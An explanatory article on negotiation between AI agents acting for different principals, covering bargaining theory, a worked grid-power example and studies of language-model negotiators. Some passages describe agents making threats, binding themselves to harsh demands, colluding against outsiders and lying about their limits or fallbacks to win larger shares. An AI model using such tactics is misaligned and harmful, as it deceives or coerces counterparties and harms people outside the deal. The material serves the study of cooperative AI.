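# Negotiation and bargaining between AI systems: how to reach agreements without races, threats or harm to outsiders

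## How AI systems bargain, and what it costs when they fail to agree

AI systems bargain when they act for different people, firms or states and try to settle a matter on which those parties' interests partly conflict. Each person, firm or state is a *principal*, and the AI system that makes, accepts and refuses offers for it is its *negotiating agent*. The theory comes mostly from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI researchers have worked on automated negotiation since the 1990s, and around 2020 some of them called for a separate field to study problems of cooperation among people and machines.

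Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a research competition in which agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Trading algorithms also bargain, in a narrow way, when they post and withdraw offers. Self-driving cars will have to bargain too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic and a second car that would make room, provided the first keeps moving and does not stay in the second car's lane. Cars of different makes would need a common standard to drive in close convoy, and their manufacturers may well disagree about whose standard to use.

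The possible future uses of AI bargaining have higher stakes. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lists dividing computing power among several claimants, reaching legal settlements, conducting diplomacy between national AI projects, and writing the specification for a successor system that two parties train jointly.

### Bargaining in the wide sense

Bargaining covers more than haggling over a price. The encyclopedia entry *Bargaining* defines it as the voluntary division of a mutual benefit between parties who share an interest in working together but disagree on how to do it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) applied the term more widely, writing that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", because each side's ability to get what it wants depends heavily on what the other side decides to do. On this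 view, a strike, a price war and one army occupying a hill while another watches are all bargaining. The parties need not talk to each other, but there must be some outcome that both want to avoid.

Schelling treated pure conflict, in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other, as a special case that would arise in a war of extermination but rarely elsewhere. Winning therefore means doing well by one's own values, whatever happens to the adversary, and a successful workers' strike may be one that never takes place. Not everyone found this obvious, and in his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be parts of a single structure until he read the book.

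Schelling separated the search for changes that profit both sides from what he called the distributional part of bargaining, in which a better bargain for one means less for the other. His example is two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Usually both sides prefer a range of outcomes to no agreement. Each would accept any of these outcomes rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so logic alone does not determine which one they reach. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in ways of giving up one's own freedom to concede. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits Schelling's book with a fundamental influence on game theory.

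### What changes when the bargainers are AI systems

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to conflicts between powerful future AI systems. He wrote it as a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. The agenda still influences the Center's priorities, according to the Center's *Research* page. Clifton expected machine intelligence to change agents' abilities to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors, and to model other agents. He also expected failed bargaining to cause greater losses as the parties become more powerful.

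Delegation is the oldest of these devices. Schelling noticed that a principal gains strength by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, as long as the other side can see this. He also noticed that an agent may have incentives of its own. Both points apply to AI agents, the first more strongly, because a human negotiator can only claim to be firm, whereas the principal of an AI agent could, at least in theory, let the other side or a mutually trusted auditor read the agent's instructions and code. It is unclear how much this would reveal when the agent is a neural network, and DiGiovanni lists tools for verifying commitments inside a model among the things that AI systems might develop.

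AI agents that can inspect each other can make new kinds of agreement. An agent could cooperate if and only if it can verify that the other agent runs the same policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this example in an April 2026 research agenda, but points out that the same ability lets an agent bind itself to a harsh demand.

AI agents can exchange offers faster than a person can follow, so a human overseer may learn of a deadlock only after it is over. A firm can also run one agent in many negotiations at once. The winning agent in the competition that MIT Sloan describes worked through the same preparation before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which no human team would keep up. A widely used agent would repeat a flaw just as consistently. Dafoe and colleagues add that machines that deal only with each other may develop a language that people find hard to interpret, and may reach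 solutions, good and bad, unlike those seen in human groups.

The same paper explains why bargaining is a separate problem from AI alignment, the effort to make a system want what its principal intends. Alignment concerns a "vertical" relation between one principal and one agent, while bargaining is "horizontal", between several principals whose wishes all count. Even two perfectly loyal agents can fail to reach a deal, because they serve different principals.

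Dafoe and colleagues also thought that AI research focused too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. When games are classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The researchers sorted citations by keyword, a rough method, and found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research.

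### Dividing a grid connection

Suppose two firms, A and B, are each building a data centre beside the same substation. The grid operator offers them one 100-megawatt (MW) connection to share, but will connect neither firm unless their negotiating agents agree on how to divide it. A can use at most 80 MW and B at most 60 MW.

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Here it is zero for both. A side's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would still prefer to no deal. Since neither firm has a fallback, each gains from any positive amount. If A could get 15 MW at another site if the talks failed, its agent should refuse anything less than 15 MW. The *surplus* is the total gain from agreement over the disagreement point. If a usable megawatt is worth the same to both firms, the surplus is 100 MW in the basic example and 85 MW if A has the other site.

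If the agents gave A 30 MW and B 70 MW, 10 MW would go unused because B can use only 60. Moving those 10 MW to A would make A better off without making B worse off. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is *efficient* if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

A can use at most 80 MW and B at most 60. If A receives x of the 100 MW, B receives 100 − x, so no power is left idle when x is between 40 and 80. The efficient outcomes therefore give A between 40 and 80 MW and B the rest.

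An agreement is efficient only relative to a set of possible outcomes, as the formal definition in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) states. If the firms could add a battery that stores A's unused night-time power for B, more outcomes would be possible, and a fixed 60–40 division might no longer be efficient. A good negotiating agent looks for such additions before it argues about shares.

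Eventually, though, the agents have to agree on shares. The efficient divisions span a range of 40 MW, and efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over another. To choose one, the agents need a *bargaining solution*, a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's that picks a single division. Without a shared rule, they may make incompatible demands. If A's agent insists on 70 MW and B's on 50 MW, the firms lose the whole 100 MW connection because their demands exceed it by 20 MW.

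### The game of Chicken

In that example, each firm loses only what it might have gained if the agents fail to agree, but often the loss is greater. Suppose instead that both data centres are running and that each agent must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to draw the larger share of power ("dare") or hold back ("yield"). If both dare, the connection fails and equipment on both sites is damaged. Game theorists call this kind of situation *Chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table lists A's payoff first, with payoffs in millions of dollars, for example.

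| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

As long as at least one agent yields, the payoffs add up to 6. Mutual yielding is unstable, because an agent that expects the other to yield gets 5 by daring and only 3 by yielding. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has two such equilibria in which the players do not randomise. In one, A dares and B yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it dares.

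There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random. Let p be the probability that B dares. A's expected payoffs are then:

- from daring, 5(1 − p) − 9p = 5 − 14p;
- from yielding, 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p.

A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives 12p = 2 and p = 1/6. The game is symmetric, so A also dares with probability 1/6, and both dare at once in 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of cases. Each agent expects 3 − 2/6 = 8/3, so together they expect 16/3, or about 5.33. Restraint would have given them a total of 6, and the whole difference comes from the 1 in 36 cases where both dare.

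The risk of a crash depends on the payoffs. Clifton uses a version in which both sides get 0 if they both yield, a lone darer gets 1 while the yielder gets −1, and a crash gives each side −10. By the same calculation, each side dares with probability 1/10, and they crash with probability 1/100. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), a crash gives both sides 0, only 1 less than a player gets by yielding to a darer. There, each side dares with probability 2/3, and they crash with probability 4/9. A worse crash makes equilibrium players dare less often, and in the grid example it would even reduce their expected loss.

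That reassurance depends on each agent judging the other correctly. In the table above, an agent does better to dare if it thinks the other's chance of daring is below 1/6. If both agents think this, both dare and they are certain to crash. DiGiovanni therefore does not assume that AI bargainers will have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments, or that they will play an equilibrium at all.

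It is no easier to predict which equilibrium they would play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes someone who must decide whether two people will play Chicken or simply receive $5 each. The right choice depends on how the pair would play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer consider equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". If two copies of one model play Chicken and nothing distinguishes their roles, they cannot reach either equilibrium in which one yields and the other dares. That leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with set probabilities. They could avoid it if each treated the other's choice as bound to match its own, since each would then expect 3 from yielding and −9 from daring. Whether a rational agent should reason that way is disputed in decision theory, and Clifton's agenda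 includes the question among its open problems.

### Why talks fail, and who else pays

Four causes of failure recur in this literature, and the grid connection can illustrate each.

- **Private information.** A would settle for 45 MW but its agent has reason to claim that it needs 65, and B's agent, guessing wrongly how much of this is bluff, pushes until the talks collapse.
- **Incompatible demands.** Each agent locks in a claim before it has seen the other's, and the claims add up to more than 100 MW.
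- **Threats.** B's agent announces that B will block the site's access road, at a cost to B as well, unless A accepts 40 MW; A refuses, and B carries it out.
- **Unenforceable promises.** A offers to hand back 20 MW next year in return for a larger share now, and B turns down a deal that would suit both because nothing would hold A to its word.

Private information and unenforceable promises are also two of the three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for wars between rational states. The third was that the parties cannot divide what they both want. Clifton gives this explanation less weight, because two countries that agree on each side's chances of winning a war could hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting.

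An agreement can also harm *outsiders*, who are affected by a negotiation but have no part in it. A and B might quickly agree that both will draw full power on winter evenings, when the neighbourhood's supply is weakest. Both firms are better off and no Pareto improvement remains *for them*, but some households lose power, and the negotiation never took them into account. Harm can also be the purpose of a deal, as when the agents of two sellers agree to keep prices high. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion first among the possible downsides of their own programme, because agents that are better at cooperating are also better at cooperating against others. Judging whether an agent has improved therefore requires looking at what it agrees to, as well as how often it reaches agreement.

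### Would capable agents avoid these failures unaided?

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem AI systems will solve on their own. The optimistic argument is that a costly breakdown leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, so agents that see this have a reason to prevent it. AI systems may also have better means of preventing it than people do, such as verifiable commitments and shared simulations. There is some historical support for this view. Clifton notes that human societies seem to have gained a great deal from trade as they got better at making credible commitments, for instance through enforceable contracts.

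The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts part of the argument. Its agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use these by default, but does not consider this assured. It worries that early systems, or the people directing them, may make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. In one of its examples, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Because verification takes time, neither learns what the other has done until both are bound, and greater intelligence later would not undo the commitments.

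Agents may also fail to coordinate even when they all see that a crash, where neither side yields, is bad for everyone. Knowing this does not tell them who should yield, and if one agent is known to avoid every crash, the other has a reason to hold out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) treat failure to coordinate as a real risk even between agents that can read each other's code and that maximise expected utility, the usual standard of rational choice. They also show that such agents can limit the damage, under certain assumptions about what each believes about the other. An optimist can answer that capable systems will satisfy those assumptions or find a better solution.

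There is little direct evidence either way. The Center reports that the models of early 2026 were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, but it calls this impression anecdotal, and models have improved since. It also leaves open whether general gains in capability will carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. If the gains do carry over, and arrive before anyone has made irreversible commitments, the optimists may be right.

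## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Efficiency alone leaves the two firms 40 MW to argue over. Since 1950, economists have looked for a principled way to choose among efficient divisions. They mostly list properties a fair rule should have, called axioms, and work out which rule has them all. Some attractive properties conflict, so every well-known rule lacks at least one.

### Three rules and what each gives up

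Let gA and gB stand for the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950, a separate idea from the Nash equilibrium, picks the agreement that makes the product gA × gB as large as possible. Nash proved that only this rule has four properties together:

- The outcome is efficient.
- Swapping the parties' labels swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else.
- Measuring one side's payoffs in other units, such as euros instead of dollars, leaves the agreement the same.
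- Striking out options that the rule did not pick leaves its choice the same. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

If a megawatt is worth the same to both firms, the product is x(100 − x), which peaks at x = 50, so each firm gets 50 MW. At that point, moving one more megawatt to A would raise A's gain by 2 per cent and cut B's by 2 per cent.

A might complain that its data centre can use 80 MW and B's only 60, yet Nash's rule still gives each side 50 MW. These limits make no difference under Nash's rule because a 50/50 split is possible with or without them. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the independence axiom in 1975 so that such facts would count. Let mA and mB be the largest gains each side could have without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Their rule picks the efficient agreement at which gA/mA = gB/mB, so that both sides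 get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If A gets x MW, then x/80 = (100 − x)/60, which gives A 57.1 MW and B 42.9 MW, or 71.4 per cent of what each could use.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the lost axiom with a form of monotonicity, which requires that better options leave no one worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the firms install a battery that lets B have up to 60 MW as long as A takes no more than 40. Above that, B's maximum falls evenly to 45 MW as A's supply rises to 80. Whatever A takes, B can have at least as much as before. But the product of gains is now largest when A gets 80 MW and B gets 45, so B loses 5 MW and has a reason to block the battery. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 66.7 MW and B 50, and both firms gain.

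That guarantee holds only while each side's best possible gain stays the same. If A expanded its site so that it could use up to 80 MW instead of 60, the rule would cut B's share from 50 MW to 42.9 MW.

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai set out in 1977, equalises the gains, gA = gB. His proportional version fixes some other ratio in advance, such as 3 to 2. Under either version, neither side loses when the options improve. But someone has to compare A's gains with B's in a common unit. If a megawatt is worth 1.5 times as much to A as to B, the egalitarian rule gives A only 40 MW and B 60 MW, because 40 × 1.5 = 60. This difference in value does not affect the division under the other two rules.

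| Division in MW (A / B) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50 / 50 | 57.1 / 42.9 | 50 / 50 |
| A megawatt is worth 1.5 times as much to A | 50 / 50 | 57.1 / 42.9 | 40 / 60 |
| A could get 15 MW at another site | 57.5 / 42.5 | 59.2 / 40.8 | 57.5 / 42.5 |
| With the battery | 80 / 45 | 66.7 / 50 | 54.5 / 54.5 |

There are many other rules. One, described in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), equalises the parties' losses relative to their best possible outcomes. It would give A 60 MW and B 40, each 20 short of its limit. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of payoffs. In the basic example, all efficient divisions tie under this rule because each adds up to 100, but if a megawatt were worth even 1 per cent more to A, the rule would give A the full 80.

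### Letting the bargaining decide

Perhaps the firms could let their agents haggle instead of choosing a rule. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein worked out how haggling would end if both sides were fully rational and knew each other's preferences. In his model, they take turns proposing a division. If the other side refuses, a round passes and the surplus is worth less to both. The *discount factor* d is the share of its value that a deal keeps after one round's delay. If d = 0.9, a deal one round later is worth 90 per cent of the same deal now.

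Suppose the proposer can expect a share s. A side that refuses proposes in the next round and gets s then, which is worth ds now. The current proposer therefore must offer ds and keeps 1 − ds. Setting s = 1 − ds gives s = 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the side that proposes first gets 1/1.9, so A would take 52.6 MW and B would accept 47.4 MW at once. With d = 0.99, A's share falls to 50.3 MW. As the loss from waiting a round shrinks, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the result approaches Nash's 50/50 split.

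When the two sides differ in patience, the first mover A gets a share of (1 − dB)/(1 − dA × dB). If dA is 0.99 and dB is 0.98, B loses about twice as much per round as A, and A gets 67.1 MW. The advantage of patience remains when offers come faster, because the split then approaches a weighted form of Nash's solution that gives the more patient side more weight.

Rubinstein's model also treats fallbacks differently from the table above. An alternative that a side can take only by leaving the talks improves that side's share only if it is worth more than what the talks would otherwise bring. If A could get 15 MW at another site but expects about 50 MW from the talks, B's agent can ignore the other site, because A is unlikely to leave for it. Anyone who applies Nash's formula must therefore decide whether A gets the 15 MW while the talks continue or only by leaving them.

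*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarises a study of more than 25 million negotiations between people on eBay, which found that more patient buyers paid lower prices. It is less obvious what patience means for an AI agent, because its principal pays for the idle data centre and the agent may not know how much that costs.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues tried to infer discount factors from behaviour. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an old Google model, bargain over a sale in which each knew the other's limit and the seller moved first. When the prompts described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, the seller took about 78 per cent of the gains, which fits a discount factor of 0.28. When the prompts told both to be patient, the seller took 63 per cent, which fits 0.59.

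Even the "patient" figure implies that a deal loses 41 per cent of its value with each round, which is absurd for agents that answer in seconds. This apparent impatience looks more like a habit produced by training and prompting than a calculation of losses from delay. A seller that opens high against a buyer that concedes easily would produce similar prices without any discounting. Later tests tend to leave the matter open. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, gives the simulated opponent a set level of urgency but gives the agent under test only a reservation value.

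A principal should therefore work out how much it loses from each day's delay and give its agent that figure. Otherwise, the split may depend on how a prompt is worded. If neither side loses anything by waiting, Rubinstein's model doesn't determine a division, and the agents need another rule.

### Two fair demands, no deal

Suppose A's principal prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B's prefers the Nash solution. A's agent insists on 57.1 MW and B's on 50 MW. These claims add up to 107.1 MW, so neither firm gets a connection, even though each agent asked for the share that a respected theory of fairness would give its firm.

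The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are fairly close to each other. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, rescaled payoffs so that each side's best possible gain is 1 and calculated how much any two rules can differ. The greatest possible distance between these two is 0.372, which occurs when Nash gives the players 0.5 and 1 and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each of them two-thirds. In the grid example, the distance is only about 0.15. The utilitarian rule can be 0.707 away from either. But when incompatible claims void the deal, a gap of 7.1 MW ends it just as a gap of 40 MW would.

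Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this failure in agents that different principals train separately. One of their games has two good outcomes. If both players choose the first option, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first outcome has the larger total and the second is more equal, so players can defend either one on principle.

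The researchers used two learning methods known to produce cooperation. One, a form of tit-for-tat, pursues a measure of joint welfare chosen by the researcher and punishes a partner that departs from it. The other, LOLA, has no stated welfare measure but makes each agent account for how its partner learns. They then paired agents from separate training runs. These agents typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In the games with several fair outcomes, agents with the same welfare measure did slightly worse with new partners than with their training partners, and agents with different measures did much worse.

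In a coin game that favours one player, the researchers scored a breakdown as 0 and the best result under either measure as 1. Two agents that both maximised total reward scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player used which measure. Some agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

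These were small networks in toy games, and each had exact information about the other's rewards. That should have made agreement easier than between real firms.

### Which norms language models apply

A language model's training gives it standards of fairness that its users did not choose. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues found that fairness in language-model bargaining emerges from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The same review reports that training an agent only for reward destroyed the balance between the two sides in a well-known bargaining game. Training on records of human negotiations is not neutral either, because models also reproduce the power imbalances in those records, according to *Differentiable Normative Guidance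 for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026).

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge their own shares, then checked which fairness criteria the accepted shares met. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and answered the same questions as 150 human participants. A division is *proportional* if each of the four gets at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation, and *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. The models were stricter than people. They accepted envy-free divisions much more readily than ones that met only weaker standards, whereas people treated some of those weaker standards as about equally fair.

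The researchers read the reasoning of three models and found that the criterion also changed with the question. When a model knew only its own bundle and values, it reasoned from its proportional share. When it could see every bundle, it reasoned about proportionality or envy if asked whether its share was acceptable, but about its own payoff if asked whether it wanted to swap. A principal therefore cannot assume that an agent which answers a fairness questionnaire correctly will apply the same norm in a negotiation.

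Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested a case closer to the grid connection. Two agents shared a stock of resources that each needed for private projects, exchanged up to five messages each, and then submitted their claims separately. If the claims exceeded the stock, both got nothing. This happened in 15.7 per cent of rounds, and in 24.7 per cent when the agents' goals conflicted most. The agents, which ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, often split the resources equally even when an unequal split would have earned more in total.

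Using the same model on both sides does not always produce better results, even if the copies share a norm. Yao and colleagues found that when goals conflicted most, pairs of Sonnet agents achieved 63.7 per cent of the best joint reward and pairs of GPT-5 mini agents 68.2 per cent, while mixed pairs achieved 79.8 per cent. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that when copies of several open-weight models could not communicate, they did worse than the Nash equilibrium baseline in games where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, though they beat it in most other two-player games.

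More reasoning does not always help models coordinate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fairly small models playing coordination games coordinated in almost all cases when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player began to press for its own preferred outcome, and they coordinated less. Today's strongest models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that more reasoning alone will produce a shared rule.

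In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games, including one in which two players each name a share and get nothing if their claims exceed the total. Across models from different developers, the average demand lay between 32 and 51 per cent, so most pairs of typical demands would fit within the total. But the game is symmetric, so every rule in the table above recommends an equal split. None of these experiments compares Nash's rule with Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so a firm with an 80 MW site would have to test for itself what share its agent treats as fair.

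### Settling a clash of norms

The simplest remedy is for the principals to agree on a rule before their agents meet, but they would then have to bargain over the rule. A knows that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is worth 7.1 MW more to it than Nash's. B can work this out too, so they may disagree about the rule just as they would have about the megawatts.

The objection is right, but it matters less once the firms have narrowed the choice to these two rules. They are then arguing over 7.1 MW instead of the original 40, although they would still lose all 100 if they failed to agree. They may also have less to argue about if a grid operator adopts one rule for all its shared connections before the firms know whether they will be the larger or the smaller user in any given case. A firm that is always the larger user would still lobby for the rule that favours larger users, so this works best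 where roles change often.

Another remedy is to build agents that accept a range of norms. Stastny and colleagues gave their tit-for-tat agent a list of welfare measures instead of one. When the agent saw its partner following a different measure, it picked again at random from its list, and it punished only real cheating. In the coin game, this raised the worst mixed score from 0.12 to 0.69, even when only one of the two agents was flexible. In the simpler game with two good outcomes, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common.

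But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A's agent will accept either rule and B's will accept only Nash's, the firms end up at 50/50 every time, so B gains by being stubborn. An agent could give its own favourite rule more weight when it picks at random, but then it would clash more often with partners that do the same. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to escape. If each side sticks to its own rule, and neither could gain by deviating if both followed the same one, then neither can get more than it would under the rule that favours it less. That limit is 50 MW for A and 42.9 MW for B, so at least 7.1 MW goes unused. An agent that does better than this against stubborn partners must be exploitable, however intelligent it is.

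The parties could also toss a coin. Choosing at random between the two rules gives A 53.6 MW on average and B 46.4, and if both firms value each megawatt equally, they could simply agree on those figures. In symmetric games, Stastny and colleagues consider a fair coin that both sides can see the most reasonable solution, because it is optimal by every impartial measure of welfare. In their unequal game, a coin toss between payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. This is better than either outcome by Nash's measure, but it is not the best option by the utilitarian or egalitarian measure, so an agent committed to one of those could refuse the coin.

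Random choice also rewards a party for proposing the rule that favours it most. A could replace the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with the equal-loss rule, which gives it 60 MW, and a coin toss between that and Nash's 50 MW would then give A 55 MW on average. The parties would therefore have to agree on a list of permitted rules first. A short list that both sides publish before they know the details of the case seems the best compromise, since each agent can then be flexible about the rules on the list and refuse any others. A later section covers improvements to bargaining that don't require an agreed split.

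### Measuring the gains

To apply any of these rules, someone has to supply figures for what each party would gain. The egalitarian rule requires the most information, because it compares A's gains with B's and so needs them in a common unit. Money is an imperfect unit for this, since a million dollars may decide whether a small firm survives and mean little to a large one. Two states bargaining over security may have no common unit at all. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's don't require the comparison, which is a strong reason to prefer them when the parties have little in common.

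They still need to know how each side's gain changes with its share. If each extra megawatt benefits A less than the last, so that A's gain grows with the square root of its megawatts, Nash's rule gives A only 40 MW, and A would do better to hide that its benefit tapers off.

Each rule rewards a different kind of lie. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A can raise its share from 57.1 MW to 62.5 MW by claiming that it can use up to 100 MW instead of 80. Under Nash's rule, A can gain 7.5 MW by falsely claiming that it could fall back on 15 MW at another site. Under the egalitarian rule, A can get 60 MW instead of 50 by persuading B that a megawatt is worth only two-thirds as much to A as to B.

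For some problems, the designer can choose a procedure that rewards honesty. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because a bidder can't do better than bidding its true value. Even then, agents may not respond as the theory expects. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials of an auction that rewards truthful bidding with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in 3.3 per cent of trials, though its bids were usually close.

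For the grid connection, figures that an engineer can check would help. A's limit could be the rated capacity of its installed equipment, and its fallback could count only if it has a signed offer for the other site. These are harder to make up than a claim about what a megawatt is worth, but they don't reflect how badly each firm needs the power.

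## Choosing the negotiating agent and setting its limits

Once a firm knows what share it wants, it has to choose an agent to bargain for it. Most agents that researchers test today are general-purpose language models with written instructions. The firm decides which model to use, how it should bargain, what to tell it and which deals it may close on its own. The evidence on these decisions comes mostly from simulated sales. The newest models tested are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Developers have released stronger ones since, so the exact figures matter less than the kinds of mistake behind them.

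### Which model to use

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each person's agent, which had a $100 budget, then used the answers to post listings, haggle and close deals on the company's Slack messaging system without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees met to swap the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

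Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then a leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know about this difference, or which market counted, until they had answered a survey. The one that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

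In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Using data from all four markets, Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may also have been better at finding promising ones.

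The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference, and a couple of dollars on a second-hand item is easy to miss. But the fairness ratings suggest that a principal cannot rely on its own satisfaction to tell whether its agent is weak.

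Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured the cost of using a weaker model for larger purchases. They had nine models, all now old, haggle over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, bought from three weaker models, it paid 7 to 14 per cent less than when it bought from another copy of itself. When the weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid only 1 to 2 per cent more. This comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, but across the study as well, changing the seller's model moved the price much more than changing the buyer's.

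A stronger model does not always win a larger share, though. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The agents had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only how likely each was. Liang and Xu compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and rationally updates those beliefs as offers come in.

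| Tier | Models | Share of possible gains realised | Rounds to agree | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

In equilibrium, the talks would have lasted 1.25 rounds on average. The flagship models took longest, apparently because they kept rejecting and improving offers where weaker models settled early. A model's tier is only a rough guide to how much of the possible gains it will realise. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 98.7 per cent and GPT-4o-mini, in the same tier, 84.6 per cent.

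How the agents divided those gains depended more on which company had made the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. Liang and Xu used the same set of prompts for all the models, so different instructions might change this ranking.

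Neither firm in the grid example is a buyer or a seller, so A cannot look up its expected share in these results. It would have to test several candidate models against several that B might use. It should compare the shares its candidates win, because a poorly chosen model may still reach deals. The agents in this study reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but many of those deals left one side with a small fraction of the gains.

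### How the agent should bargain

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran every agent on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and let people vary the instructions. The competition included more than 180,000 negotiations. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with all the others over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Another model scored each agent's prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firm pursuit of one's own interests), and a prompt could score high on both.

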